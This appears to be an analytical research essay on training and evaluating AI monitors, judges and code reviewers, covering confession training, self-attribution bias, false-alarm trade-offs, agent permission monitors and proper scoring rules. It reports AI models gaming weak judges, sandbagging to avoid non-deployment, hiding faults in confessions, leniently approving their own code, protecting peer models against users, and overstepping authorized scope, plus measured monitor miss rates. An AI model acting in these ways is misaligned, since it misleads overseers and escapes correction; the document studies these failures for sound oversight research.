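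With separate rewards, a model earns more by confessing honestly as long as an honest confession is more convincing than a lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself, collect a reward and keep what it gained by cheating.

The argument for confession training is that honesty is usually the easiest way to satisfy the confession judge, even if that judge can be fooled. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the task's judge, it learns to trick the judge. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.

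An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, such as alternating 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at recognizing failures. The same weak judge also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Word counts are an especially favourable case, however, because anyone who knows which sentence to look at can check the admission by counting.

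In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As described, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour if it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, but only 5.5% if it had misbehaved in 80%.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to report a specific failure instead of saying it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, its confessions changed little, so the training doesn't seem to have caused many false confessions. Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, where the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored too well, and it gave wrong answers on purpose.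 In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them.

These results don't show whether the training made the model more honest. OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. The improvement may therefore come from more thorough checking, which is valuable in itself. A stricter test would be to start with a model that lies in its confessions and check whether the training stops it.

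Honest confessions are harder to reward when the misbehaviour is subtle. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of noticing that a confession leaves out a clever shortcut, and a 10% chance of misunderstanding an honest description of the shortcut and marking it as wrong. The model then does better by listing some minor faults and omitting the shortcut. The designer could give more reward for admitting more serious faults, but the reward would then depend on the verdict, and it would encourage invented confessions unless the judge could reliably reject them.

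A model can also learn to admit faults by imitation. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They then gave it tasks with a hidden objective, and it tended to reveal that objective under questioning, even when it was pressured in its instructions to keep it secret. Because the model learned by copying examples of admission, no reward for its answers could conflict with honesty. However, the training deliberately made its first answers less accurate.

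### What separate rewards leave in place

Separate rewards remove the model's incentive to approve its own work, but they don't provide an independent checker, since the same weights produce both the work and the report. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing weights, because a confessing model has access to the internal computations behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They have not yet tested how much this access helps.

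The same closeness can make a model lenient, even without a reward for leniency. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as changes to code. Each model rated an action either in a new conversation, where a user presented it, or just after taking it, in the same response or the next one. The action was the same each time, so its quality could not explain a difference in the ratings.

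The models were more lenient when the conversation implied that the action was theirs. On code, they rated a working change above a failing one in 99% of pairs when rating in a new conversation, 92% when rating their previous response, and 89% when rating the code within the same response. The leniency raised the ratings of failing changes more than those of working ones. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a change in which it had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

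Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was usually strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and it often disappeared for actions taken by other models. This makes the bias easy to overlook, because a monitor tested on a fixed set of other models' outputs may perform almost perfectly and then do much worse when it reviews its own. The tests used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long, real-world tasks is unknown.

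The proof-writing model in DeepSeekMath-V2 assesses its proof within the same output, and a confession follows the answer in the same conversation. This placement implies that the model wrote the work it is assessing, and Khullar and colleagues name confessions as an example. Training with a reward for accuracy may overcome the resulting leniency, since none of the models in their experiments had received such training for these tasks. The simplest remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and have the model assess it there. However, the model then loses access to the computations that produced its answer, and Barak and colleagues hope to benefit from that access.

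Even in a new conversation, a checker may favour models from its own family. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how well AI agents handled customers' complaints. Compared with the other three judges, each was most generous to agents from its own family, and GPT-5 showed the weakest preference. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the other judges may have favoured their own families too.

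Other researchers found little or no favouritism. For *AgentAbstain* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether AI agents knew when not to act. It gave the newer GPT-5.5 a score of 52.6%, between the 51.2% and 55.2% given by judges from two other model families. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested whether judges approved more of the failed attempts made by agents from their own family, allowing for differences in how hard each agent's failures are to spot. A Qwen judge was harsher on its own family, and GPT-5-mini showed no difference on average across six judging methods. With the simplest method, it approved 11 percentage points more of its own family's failures than expected, but this result was borderline and based on only 56 failures.

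Related models can also share blind spots without favouring each other. Suppose a model and its checker each miss 10% of the model's faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the faults escape both. But if learning from similar data leaves both unable to detect the same 8%, at least 8% escape, even if both report honestly. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) therefore warns against treating agreement between related models as independent confirmation.

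In each round of training DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues started the proof-writing model from the judge's weights. From the second round on, they started the judge from a model that could both write and judge proofs. If one model overlooks a type of error, the other is therefore likely to miss it too. The reward for accurate self-assessment can't correct this, because it measures accuracy by the judge's score.

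Deliberate collusion between copies of a model is a separate concern. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models sometimes act against their users' instructions to protect another model. Copies can share blind spots without any such intent, and a larger reward for admitting faults doesn't help a model that is confused about what it did wrong. A checker with different training is more likely to see the fault, if it is capable enough to recognize it.

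## Reviewers in use: the cost of false alarms and the pull towards approval

Users notice a reviewer's false alarms because each one interrupts them, but they rarely notice its misses. If false alarms become too frequent, people ignore the reviewer or switch it off. Developers therefore have a reason to choose the versions, prompts and settings that flag the least, and these choices can make a reviewer lean towards approval even if its training reward did not.

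Developers often complain that AI reviewers produce too much noise. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers reported that AI review comments were too wordy or complex, and 39% that there were too many. GitHub aimed for thoroughness when it began building its Copilot code reviewer in 2024. By the time it published *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, it had decided that "silence is better than noise", and the reviewer was making no comment in 29% of its reviews.

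Some companies accept many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes how Tencent, a Chinese technology company, set its conventional bug-finding tools to miss as little as possible. More than 90% of the tools' warnings are false alarms, and developers check every warning by hand.

### What a comment is worth

For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. In their post of December 2025, they give the value of a comment as

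*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is the cost it saves if it is right, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. They don't derive a threshold, but one follows directly. The comment is worth making when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

This threshold is the same as the one for Agarwal and colleagues' auditor, with a person's checking time in place of the cost of an audit. The table uses invented figures, in minutes of a programmer's time, with *V* = 5 and *F* = 15.

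| Possible problem | Cost saved if it is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake in a code comment | 4 | above 1, so never worth reporting |
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 27% |
| Bug that would take down a service | 600 | 3% |

This formula does not favour approval for its own sake. It accounts for misses through *S*, and the reviewer should report a serious bug even on slight suspicion. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a correct comment about style can have negative value, as in the first row.

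The result depends heavily on *F*, which is hard to estimate. Suppose the reviewer would save a team 6,000 minutes over the next year, and each false alarm adds one percentage point to the chance that the team switches it off. Each false alarm then loses the team another 60 minutes on average, so *F* rises from 15 to 75. The threshold for an ordinary bug rises from 27% to 59%, and for the service-breaking bug from 3% to 12%. A developer who fears losing users can justify a reviewer that flags far fewer possible bugs without changing the estimated harm from any bug.

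OpenAI has not published values for these costs. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance between precision and recall an "opinionated guess" and let users change it through written instructions.

### What OpenAI trained and what it prompted

The formula describes the comments that Trębacz and colleagues want, but they don't say that they used it as a training reward. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) states only that the company trained GPT-5-Codex specifically to review code and find critical flaws. Experienced engineers rated its comments on recent changes to open-source projects and found them less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of GPT-5, the general-purpose model it came from. These ratings evaluated the model's comments and don't show how the training reward scored a miss or a false alarm.

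Prompts also have a large effect. Trębacz and colleagues gave the same model instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and the model moved from high precision to high recall. Training, access to the whole code base and the ability to run code improved both measures. The low number of false alarms therefore comes partly from better judgment, not only from a higher threshold for reporting.

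In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six reviewers raised fewer false alarms when the prompt asked only for a verdict than when it also asked for an explanation and a repair. If 10% of programs were faulty, about 35% of those rejected under the longer prompt would be correct.

### Judging reviewers by the comments people act on

OpenAI's reviewer leaves comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes.

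The other 54% of comments are not all false alarms. Some may be correct but unimportant, and authors may leave others for later. An author can also change the code without fixing the problem, or change it because of a mistaken comment. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) therefore treats applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing a fault as separate outcomes. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) reports that the share of reviewed changes on which developers respond ranges from about 32% to 61% across tools, mainly because some tools run inside automated pipelines and others invite a reply. The gap between 46% and 53% may likewise reflect who handled the comments.

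People can also reject correct comments. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing some of its comments at first and finding only after an hour's investigation that they were right. A reward based on users' reactions would count such a comment as wrong if the user stopped investigating too soon. It would favour comments about faults that are easy to confirm, although programmers may most need help with subtle ones.

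Some developers use these reactions to decide which version of a reviewer to release. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, improved its reviewer, Bugbot. The team would make a change, measure the resolution rate (the share of reported bugs that programmers fixed before merging the code), and release the change if the rate rose. Suppose a reviewer makes ten comments, of which five are right and lead to fixes. If it drops its four least certain comments, one of them right, its resolution rate rises from 50% to 67%. A developer looking only at the rate would release this version, even though it finds one bug fewer.

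This is a risk of the measure. Zhao reports that Bugbot found more bugs as its resolution rate rose from 52% to 78%. Bugbot also learns from human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. In Zhao's comparison on public projects, OpenAI's reviewer had a resolution rate of 45%, close to OpenAI's own figures, although a competitor published the comparison and used a language model to decide which comments had led to fixes.

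Anthropic's reviewer also shows that a reviewer can comment often and still draw few complaints. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. However, that figure excludes any bad comments that engineers ignored without marking, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer misses problems.

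Training directly on users' reactions makes the same choice explicit. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits as a person types, is not a checker, but its developers have published a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so it should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions in total as before, so the model had mostly dropped suggestions that users would have rejected.

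Another Cursor model, a coding agent, did become too passive. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the agent received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward. A code reviewer trained on reactions to its comments could learn to stay silent in the same way, because nobody reacts to a comment it didn't make.

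### One reviewer for training and another for people

The same formula helps to explain why Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a checker used in training than from a reviewer that people use. During training, nobody spends time reading the comments or loses patience, so *V* is close to zero and *F* is smaller. If *V* is 0, *F* is 5 and *S* is still 60, the threshold falls from 27% to 8%.

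The two checkers also have different information. A training task can include details that let the checker enforce exact requirements, but a reviewer of real projects often has to guess the programmer's intent from incomplete instructions, and an apparent fault may be deliberate.

Using the sensitive checker for both jobs would therefore burden people with false alarms. If the quiet one did both, more faulty code would earn full reward, and the code-writing model could learn to produce the kinds of fault the reviewer tends not to report. OpenAI's deployed reviewer and code writer are also the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues check for this by comparing how often people act on comments about Codex-written and human-written code. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, although in a test on known bugs it found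 more of the bugs in human-written code.

The bugs in that test came from comments that an earlier reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so a type of bug that both reviewers overlook doesn't appear in it. Most measures of recall have this limitation.

### What Auto-review's approval rate measures

Auto-review, the monitor mentioned in the introduction, allows or blocks a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI released it in April 2026 to replace most human approvals, and Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions now stop for a person about 200 times less often. As a measure of usability, they report that it approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from OpenAI's staff.

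Almost all real requests are harmless, so a usable monitor needs a high approval rate. A high rate limits false alarms, since a monitor that blocks 0.9% of requests can't wrongly block more than that. But it is almost no guide to how many harmful requests the monitor misses. The table shows four invented monitors, each reviewing 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful.

| Monitor | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Approval rate |
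|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 90 | 800 | 99.11% |
| Equally noisy, but catches nothing | 0 | 800 | 99.20% |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 99.90% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A monitor that approves everything has the highest approval rate. Selecting versions by approval rate alone would be like adding a fixed bonus for approval to the reward, which raises the monitor's threshold for flagging. Comparing the monitor's verdicts with users' own approvals, as Trębacz and colleagues did, helps only if users read what they approve.

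They measured safety separately, on partly synthetic test cases, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review blocked 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions planted by an attacker. The second figure covers only three kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when all categories are included, mostly because Auto-review rated the remaining actions as not serious enough to block. The researchers often agreed with those ratings, so some of the misses may be disagreements about where the threshold should be.

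The post doesn't describe any special training for Auto-review. At launch, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, with a written policy. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains how organizations can edit that policy. If too many routine safe actions need review, it advises allowing them inside the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. This could lower the approval rate without making the reviewer any worse, because fewer harmless requests would reach it.

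### Claude Code's two-stage monitor

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar monitor called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the monitor's two stages, which both use the same general-purpose model. The first stage decides quickly and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action more carefully and can approve it.

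| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so this trade-off comes from prompting and the extra reasoning, not from a training reward. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous overeager ones. The second stage then prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm. Deleting a production database could easily be that harmful, but most unwanted edits probably aren't.

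These figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. The 17% comes from real incidents, while OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions comes from partly synthetic ones. The 17% is also based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

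### The case for fewer alarms

A monitor that raises fewer alarms can prevent more harm than a more sensitive one if the sensitive one would lead people to turn off review altogether. Suppose a sensitive monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions but only 40% of users keep it on, while a less sensitive one catches 80% and 90% of users keep it on. If the remaining users have no protection, the sensitive monitor stops 38% of all dangerous actions and the less sensitive one stops 72%.

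People avoid frequent interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. People who keep the checks approve 97% of requests. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox.

Human review can also be a weak alternative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already seen at least 50 requests blocked only about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, so they may have been less careful than usual.

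The evidence from real sessions is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for examination, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode when working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. If others do the same, manual sessions would contain seriously harmful actions more often even if both kinds of review were equally good.

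A developer can also reduce the harm each false alarm does, instead of the number of false alarms. Both monitors give the agent a reason when they block an action, so it can look for a safer way to continue. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. This lowers *F* in the formula for the value of a comment, so the developer can use a lower threshold.

### Misses that nobody reports

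The argument for a quiet monitor depends on knowing what it misses, and ordinary use provides little information about that. The number of blocked actions doesn't measure it either, since some blocks may be false alarms. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a blocked action and treats this as evidence that the monitor is working. But if the false alarm rate were 0.4% per action and every session had 26 actions, about 10% of sessions would include a false alarm even if none of the actions were dangerous.

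Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code tasks with a clear aim but an unclear scope, and found that 81% of the actions that went too far were allowed to proceed. More than a third of all the actions never reached the monitor, but its miss rate was still 70% on those that did. The paper notes that these tasks differ from ordinary use, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

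*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex on the same set of tasks, along with Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code.

| Monitor | Approved, among actions outside the permitted scope | Approved, among permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 63% |
| Codex | 93% | 90% |
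| Qwen Code | 80% | 69% |

None of the monitors distinguished significantly between permitted and forbidden actions. A lean towards approval can't be the main explanation, because the monitors also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted actions. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against them appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying to keep colleagues' files.

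When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and had the monitors judge the same actions again, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarm rates fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Changing the flagging threshold instead would normally have lowered one rate and raised the other.

Some of the remaining misses came from how Codex's monitor weighs harm. In one run with the rules added, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as probably unauthorized by the user. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. Approving on those grounds is reasonable if the user mainly wants to prevent serious damage, but not if the user expects the monitor to enforce every stated limit.

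## Rewarding a stated probability and setting the flagging threshold separately

Most of the rewards described so far score a verdict, so the designer has to choose the flagging threshold before training. Alternatively, the monitor can state the probability that an item is faulty and earn a reward for the accuracy of that number. Someone else then decides how high the probability must be for an item to be flagged. The monitor gives no verdict during training, so the reward can't favour one verdict over another.

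This works only if the monitor is *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the items to which it gives a 70% chance of a fault are in fact faulty, and likewise for every other probability. The ICLR blog post *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the example that, over many days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain on 70% of them.

### Proper scoring rules

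Let *q* be the probability the monitor states and *p* the probability its evidence supports. Let *y* be 1 if the item is faulty and 0 if it is acceptable. A reward is a *proper scoring rule* if its average is highest when *q* = *p*, and strictly proper if every other *q* gives a lower average. Gneiting and Raftery describe the whole class of these rules in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007).

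The best-known rule comes from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), published in a weather journal. As a reward, it is

1 − (*q* − *y*)².

The item is faulty with probability *p*, so the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term contains *q*, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. Overstating the probability by 0.1 loses exactly as much as understating it by 0.1.

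The logarithmic rule gives ln *q* for a faulty item and ln(1 − *q*) for an acceptable one. The slope of its average is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. Its penalty has no limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. When an item is faulty, a monitor that stated a 1% chance of a fault loses 4.6, one that stated 0.1% loses 6.9, and one that stated zero loses an infinite amount.

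The two rules also differ in which mistakes they take seriously. The table shows the average loss from misstating a probability.

| Mistake | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Saying 40% when the evidence supports 50% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| Saying 0.1% when the evidence supports 2% | 0.0004 | 0.041 |

If the monitor watches for rare, dangerous actions, the mistake in the lower row matters more, but the Brier rule barely penalizes it.

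To see why, suppose a designer doesn't know what threshold people will use and draws one, *t*, uniformly between 0 and 1 for each item. A penalty of *t* for a false alarm and 1 − *t* for a miss makes *t* the right threshold for flagging. If the monitor states a probability *q* that the item is faulty, its average penalty is (1 − *q*)²/2 when the item is faulty and *q*²/2 when it is acceptable, which is half the Brier penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this argument for models that choose between answering and abstaining.

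The Brier rule gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic rule weights them by 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], which is largest near 0 and 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that other weightings also reward honest probabilities. If all the weight is on a single threshold, the rule becomes an ordinary reward for verdicts.

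### What a distance reward elicits

The original reward for the proof judge in DeepSeekMath-V2 was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and an expert's. This resembles the Brier rule, but it isn't proper. If the judge thinks a proof is 60% likely to deserve 1 and 40% likely to deserve 0, it maximizes its expected reward by giving a score of 1 rather than reporting its 60% estimate.

| Score given | Average reward, distance | Average reward, squared distance |
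|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The judge gets the highest expected reward by reporting 1, even though its own probability is well below 1. With only two possible outcomes, the expected distance reward is a straight line in *q*, so the best report is always 0 or 1, unless the judge's probability is 50%, in which case all reports do equally well. The judge therefore has the same incentive as if it gave yes-or-no verdicts and were rewarded for accuracy.

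A score of 1 from such a judge can therefore mean that the proof is 51% or 99% likely to be sound. A score of 0.5 is meant to indicate a small flaw, not doubt. A single score is enough for someone who wants the most likely grade, but not for someone who wants to accept only near-certain proofs.

Running the judge many times only partly solves the problem. In the proof search that used the most compute, Shao and colleagues stopped revising a proof once it had passed all 64 checks. This is a strict test if the judge makes different mistakes in different runs. But if every run estimates the same 60% chance that the proof is correct, the reward trains every run to output 1, and the proof passes all 64 checks.

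If the judge is scored by squared distance, it would do best to report the average score it expects, here 0.6. That number is still ambiguous, because an expected score of 0.5 could mean that a small flaw is certain or that a fatal flaw is as likely as not. A judge with three possible grades should therefore state a probability for each.

### One monitor with two thresholds

Suppose a calibrated monitor has two jobs. It reviews code changes, where a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, and a coding agent's actions, where a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. By the earlier formula, the flagging threshold is 0.5 for code changes and 0.02 for the agent's actions. For simplicity, assume the monitor states the same mix of probabilities in both jobs.

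| Stated chance of a fault | Items | Faulty | Code changes (threshold 0.5) | Agent's actions (threshold 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | approve | approve |
| 5% | 120 | 6 | approve | flag |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | approve | flag |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | flag | flag |

On the code changes, the program flags 30 items, of which 24 are faulty. On the agent's actions, it flags 200 and misses only 4 of the 49 dangerous ones, with 155 false alarms. If it used a threshold of 0.5 for both jobs, it would miss 25 dangerous actions. Counting each miss as 49 false alarms, the total harm from reviewing the actions would rise from 351 to 1,231. People can change the threshold without retraining the monitor, and they can debate the harms openly because these are no longer hidden in a reward.

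The separation also lets a new monitor that states better probabilities use the old thresholds. *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* points out that when the meaning of a probability is stable, other parts of a system don't have to change whenever someone replaces the model.

If faults become rarer, the monitor's stated probabilities need correcting. If faulty and acceptable items each look the same as before, the correction is to multiply the stated odds by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old. Suppose the monitor learned from data with 5% faulty items and moves to a product where 0.1% are faulty. A stated 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 4 × (1/999) × 19 ≈ 0.076, a probability of about 7%. The same correction lets a designer train the monitor on equal numbers of faulty and acceptable items without making it flag too much.

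### Models that state confidence in their own answers

In many experiments with these rewards, a model answers a question and states how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and *q* is the model's confidence in its answer. The training questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the needed paragraphs. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the answers were right, in percentage points.

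| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier rule | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model stating the confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On other datasets the error was still 21 points, but that was less than half the error from training on correctness alone.

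The setup in the last row is closest to a monitor, since a second model reads the first one's reasoning and answer and states the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained this second model directly on labels with the logarithmic rule, and it did nearly as well as the model that assessed itself. On mathematics, both had a calibration error of 10 points, and the second model was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

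An answerer's reward needs the correctness term because the answerer can influence the outcome it is predicting. Under the Brier rule alone, a model with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average by saying so. It loses nothing if it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states zero confidence. With the correctness term, an honest model earns *p*² on average, so it always gains from a better answer. That protection fails if the scoring rule penalizes too heavily. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.31, while deliberate failure earns zero. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to fail on purpose on some questions under rewards with this loophole.

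A monitor can't change whether an item is faulty, so a designer can train the monitor on a proper scoring rule alone. This doesn't hold for a model that writes a proof and assesses it in the same output, because that model, like one answering a question, can affect whether its work is faulty.

### Training monitors and judges to state probabilities

The two common ways to get a probability from a language model are to have it write a number and to read the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no" when it gives its verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the sampled verdict as a one-bit version of that probability, which loses most of the information about which items are more doubtful.

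Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, took the second approach with monitors that decide whether a user's prompt is safe. They trained the monitors on 500 examples from an OpenAI moderation dataset and also tested them on XSTest, a set of prompts not used in training. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

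| Training | Accuracy, moderation | Calibration error | Accuracy, XSTest | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 17.3 | 83.6% | 15.5 |
| Logarithmic rule, verdict only | 88.1% | 3.9 | 86.8% | 6.8 |
| 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one | 88.8% | 10.7 | 86.2% | 13.5 |
| The same, plus a calibration term | 88.5% | 7.1 | 88.7% | 6.4 |

The reward for correct verdicts made the monitor more accurate but left it badly overconfident. The comparison with the logarithmic rule is imperfect, because the monitors trained with this reward reasoned before answering and the one trained with the logarithmic rule did not. After reasoning, even the untrained model gave its verdict a probability above 99% in 97% of samples. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with reasoning for the opposite verdict, it switched to that verdict in 97% of cases and was usually just as certain.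 The verdict only repeated the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability was little evidence of whether the reasoning was right.

The calibration term in the last row trains the model towards certainty after a correct verdict and towards an even split after a wrong one. This isn't a proper scoring rule. If a verdict has an 80% chance of being right, the term pulls the model's stated confidence towards 90% (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%). At an accuracy of 88.5%, it would leave the monitor about 6 percentage points too confident on average, which is not far from the errors in the table.

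The judge in *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) read two solutions to a problem, reasoned about them, and wrote a rating from 0 to 10 for how likely each was to be correct. Before training, it gave high ratings to almost everything. Reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward made it much better at recognizing wrong solutions, including cases where both were wrong. After the researchers added programming problems, the ratings bunched around 5, which is the sensible rating when a judge can't tell whether a solution is correct. In response, they allowed longer reasoning and removed the hardest problems.

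To avoid infinite penalties in that reward, the researchers converted each rating *v* to a probability of 0.1 + 0.08*v* before scoring it. The best rating for a solution with a 70% chance of being correct is therefore 7.5, and every solution above 90% should get a 10. The ratings can't be used to flag only solutions with more than a 2% chance of a fault, because a solution with a 2% chance and one with a 9% chance should both get a 10.

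### How the training method can undo the rule

Garg and colleagues chose the logarithmic reward because squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. In theory it shouldn't, since squared error (the Brier rule) is a proper scoring rule. One possible cause is that standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also cancelled unequal penalties in the work of Zuo and colleagues.

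Suppose the monitor's outputs for an item all state probabilities close to *Q*. Under the Brier rule, a faulty item pushes the stated probability up with a strength proportional to 1 − *Q*, and an acceptable one pushes it down with a strength proportional to *Q*. Over many items that the monitor can't tell apart, the pushes balance when *Q* = *p*. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push equally strong, so the stated probability drifts towards 1 if *p* is above one half and towards 0 if it is below, as it would under a distance reward. The logarithmic rule has the same problem when the outputs in a group are close together. This calculation doesn't come from any of these papers, but *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division for a related reason, which is to make the size of each update depend on the scoring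 rule and not on the particular forecasts in a group.

They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to forecast news events, using about 7,000 questions with known outcomes. Like a monitor, a forecaster can't change the outcome. The table shows results on 965 new questions, 28.5% of which had the answer "yes". The last row is calculated for comparison.

| Reward | Average Brier penalty | Calibration error |
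|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 11.0 |
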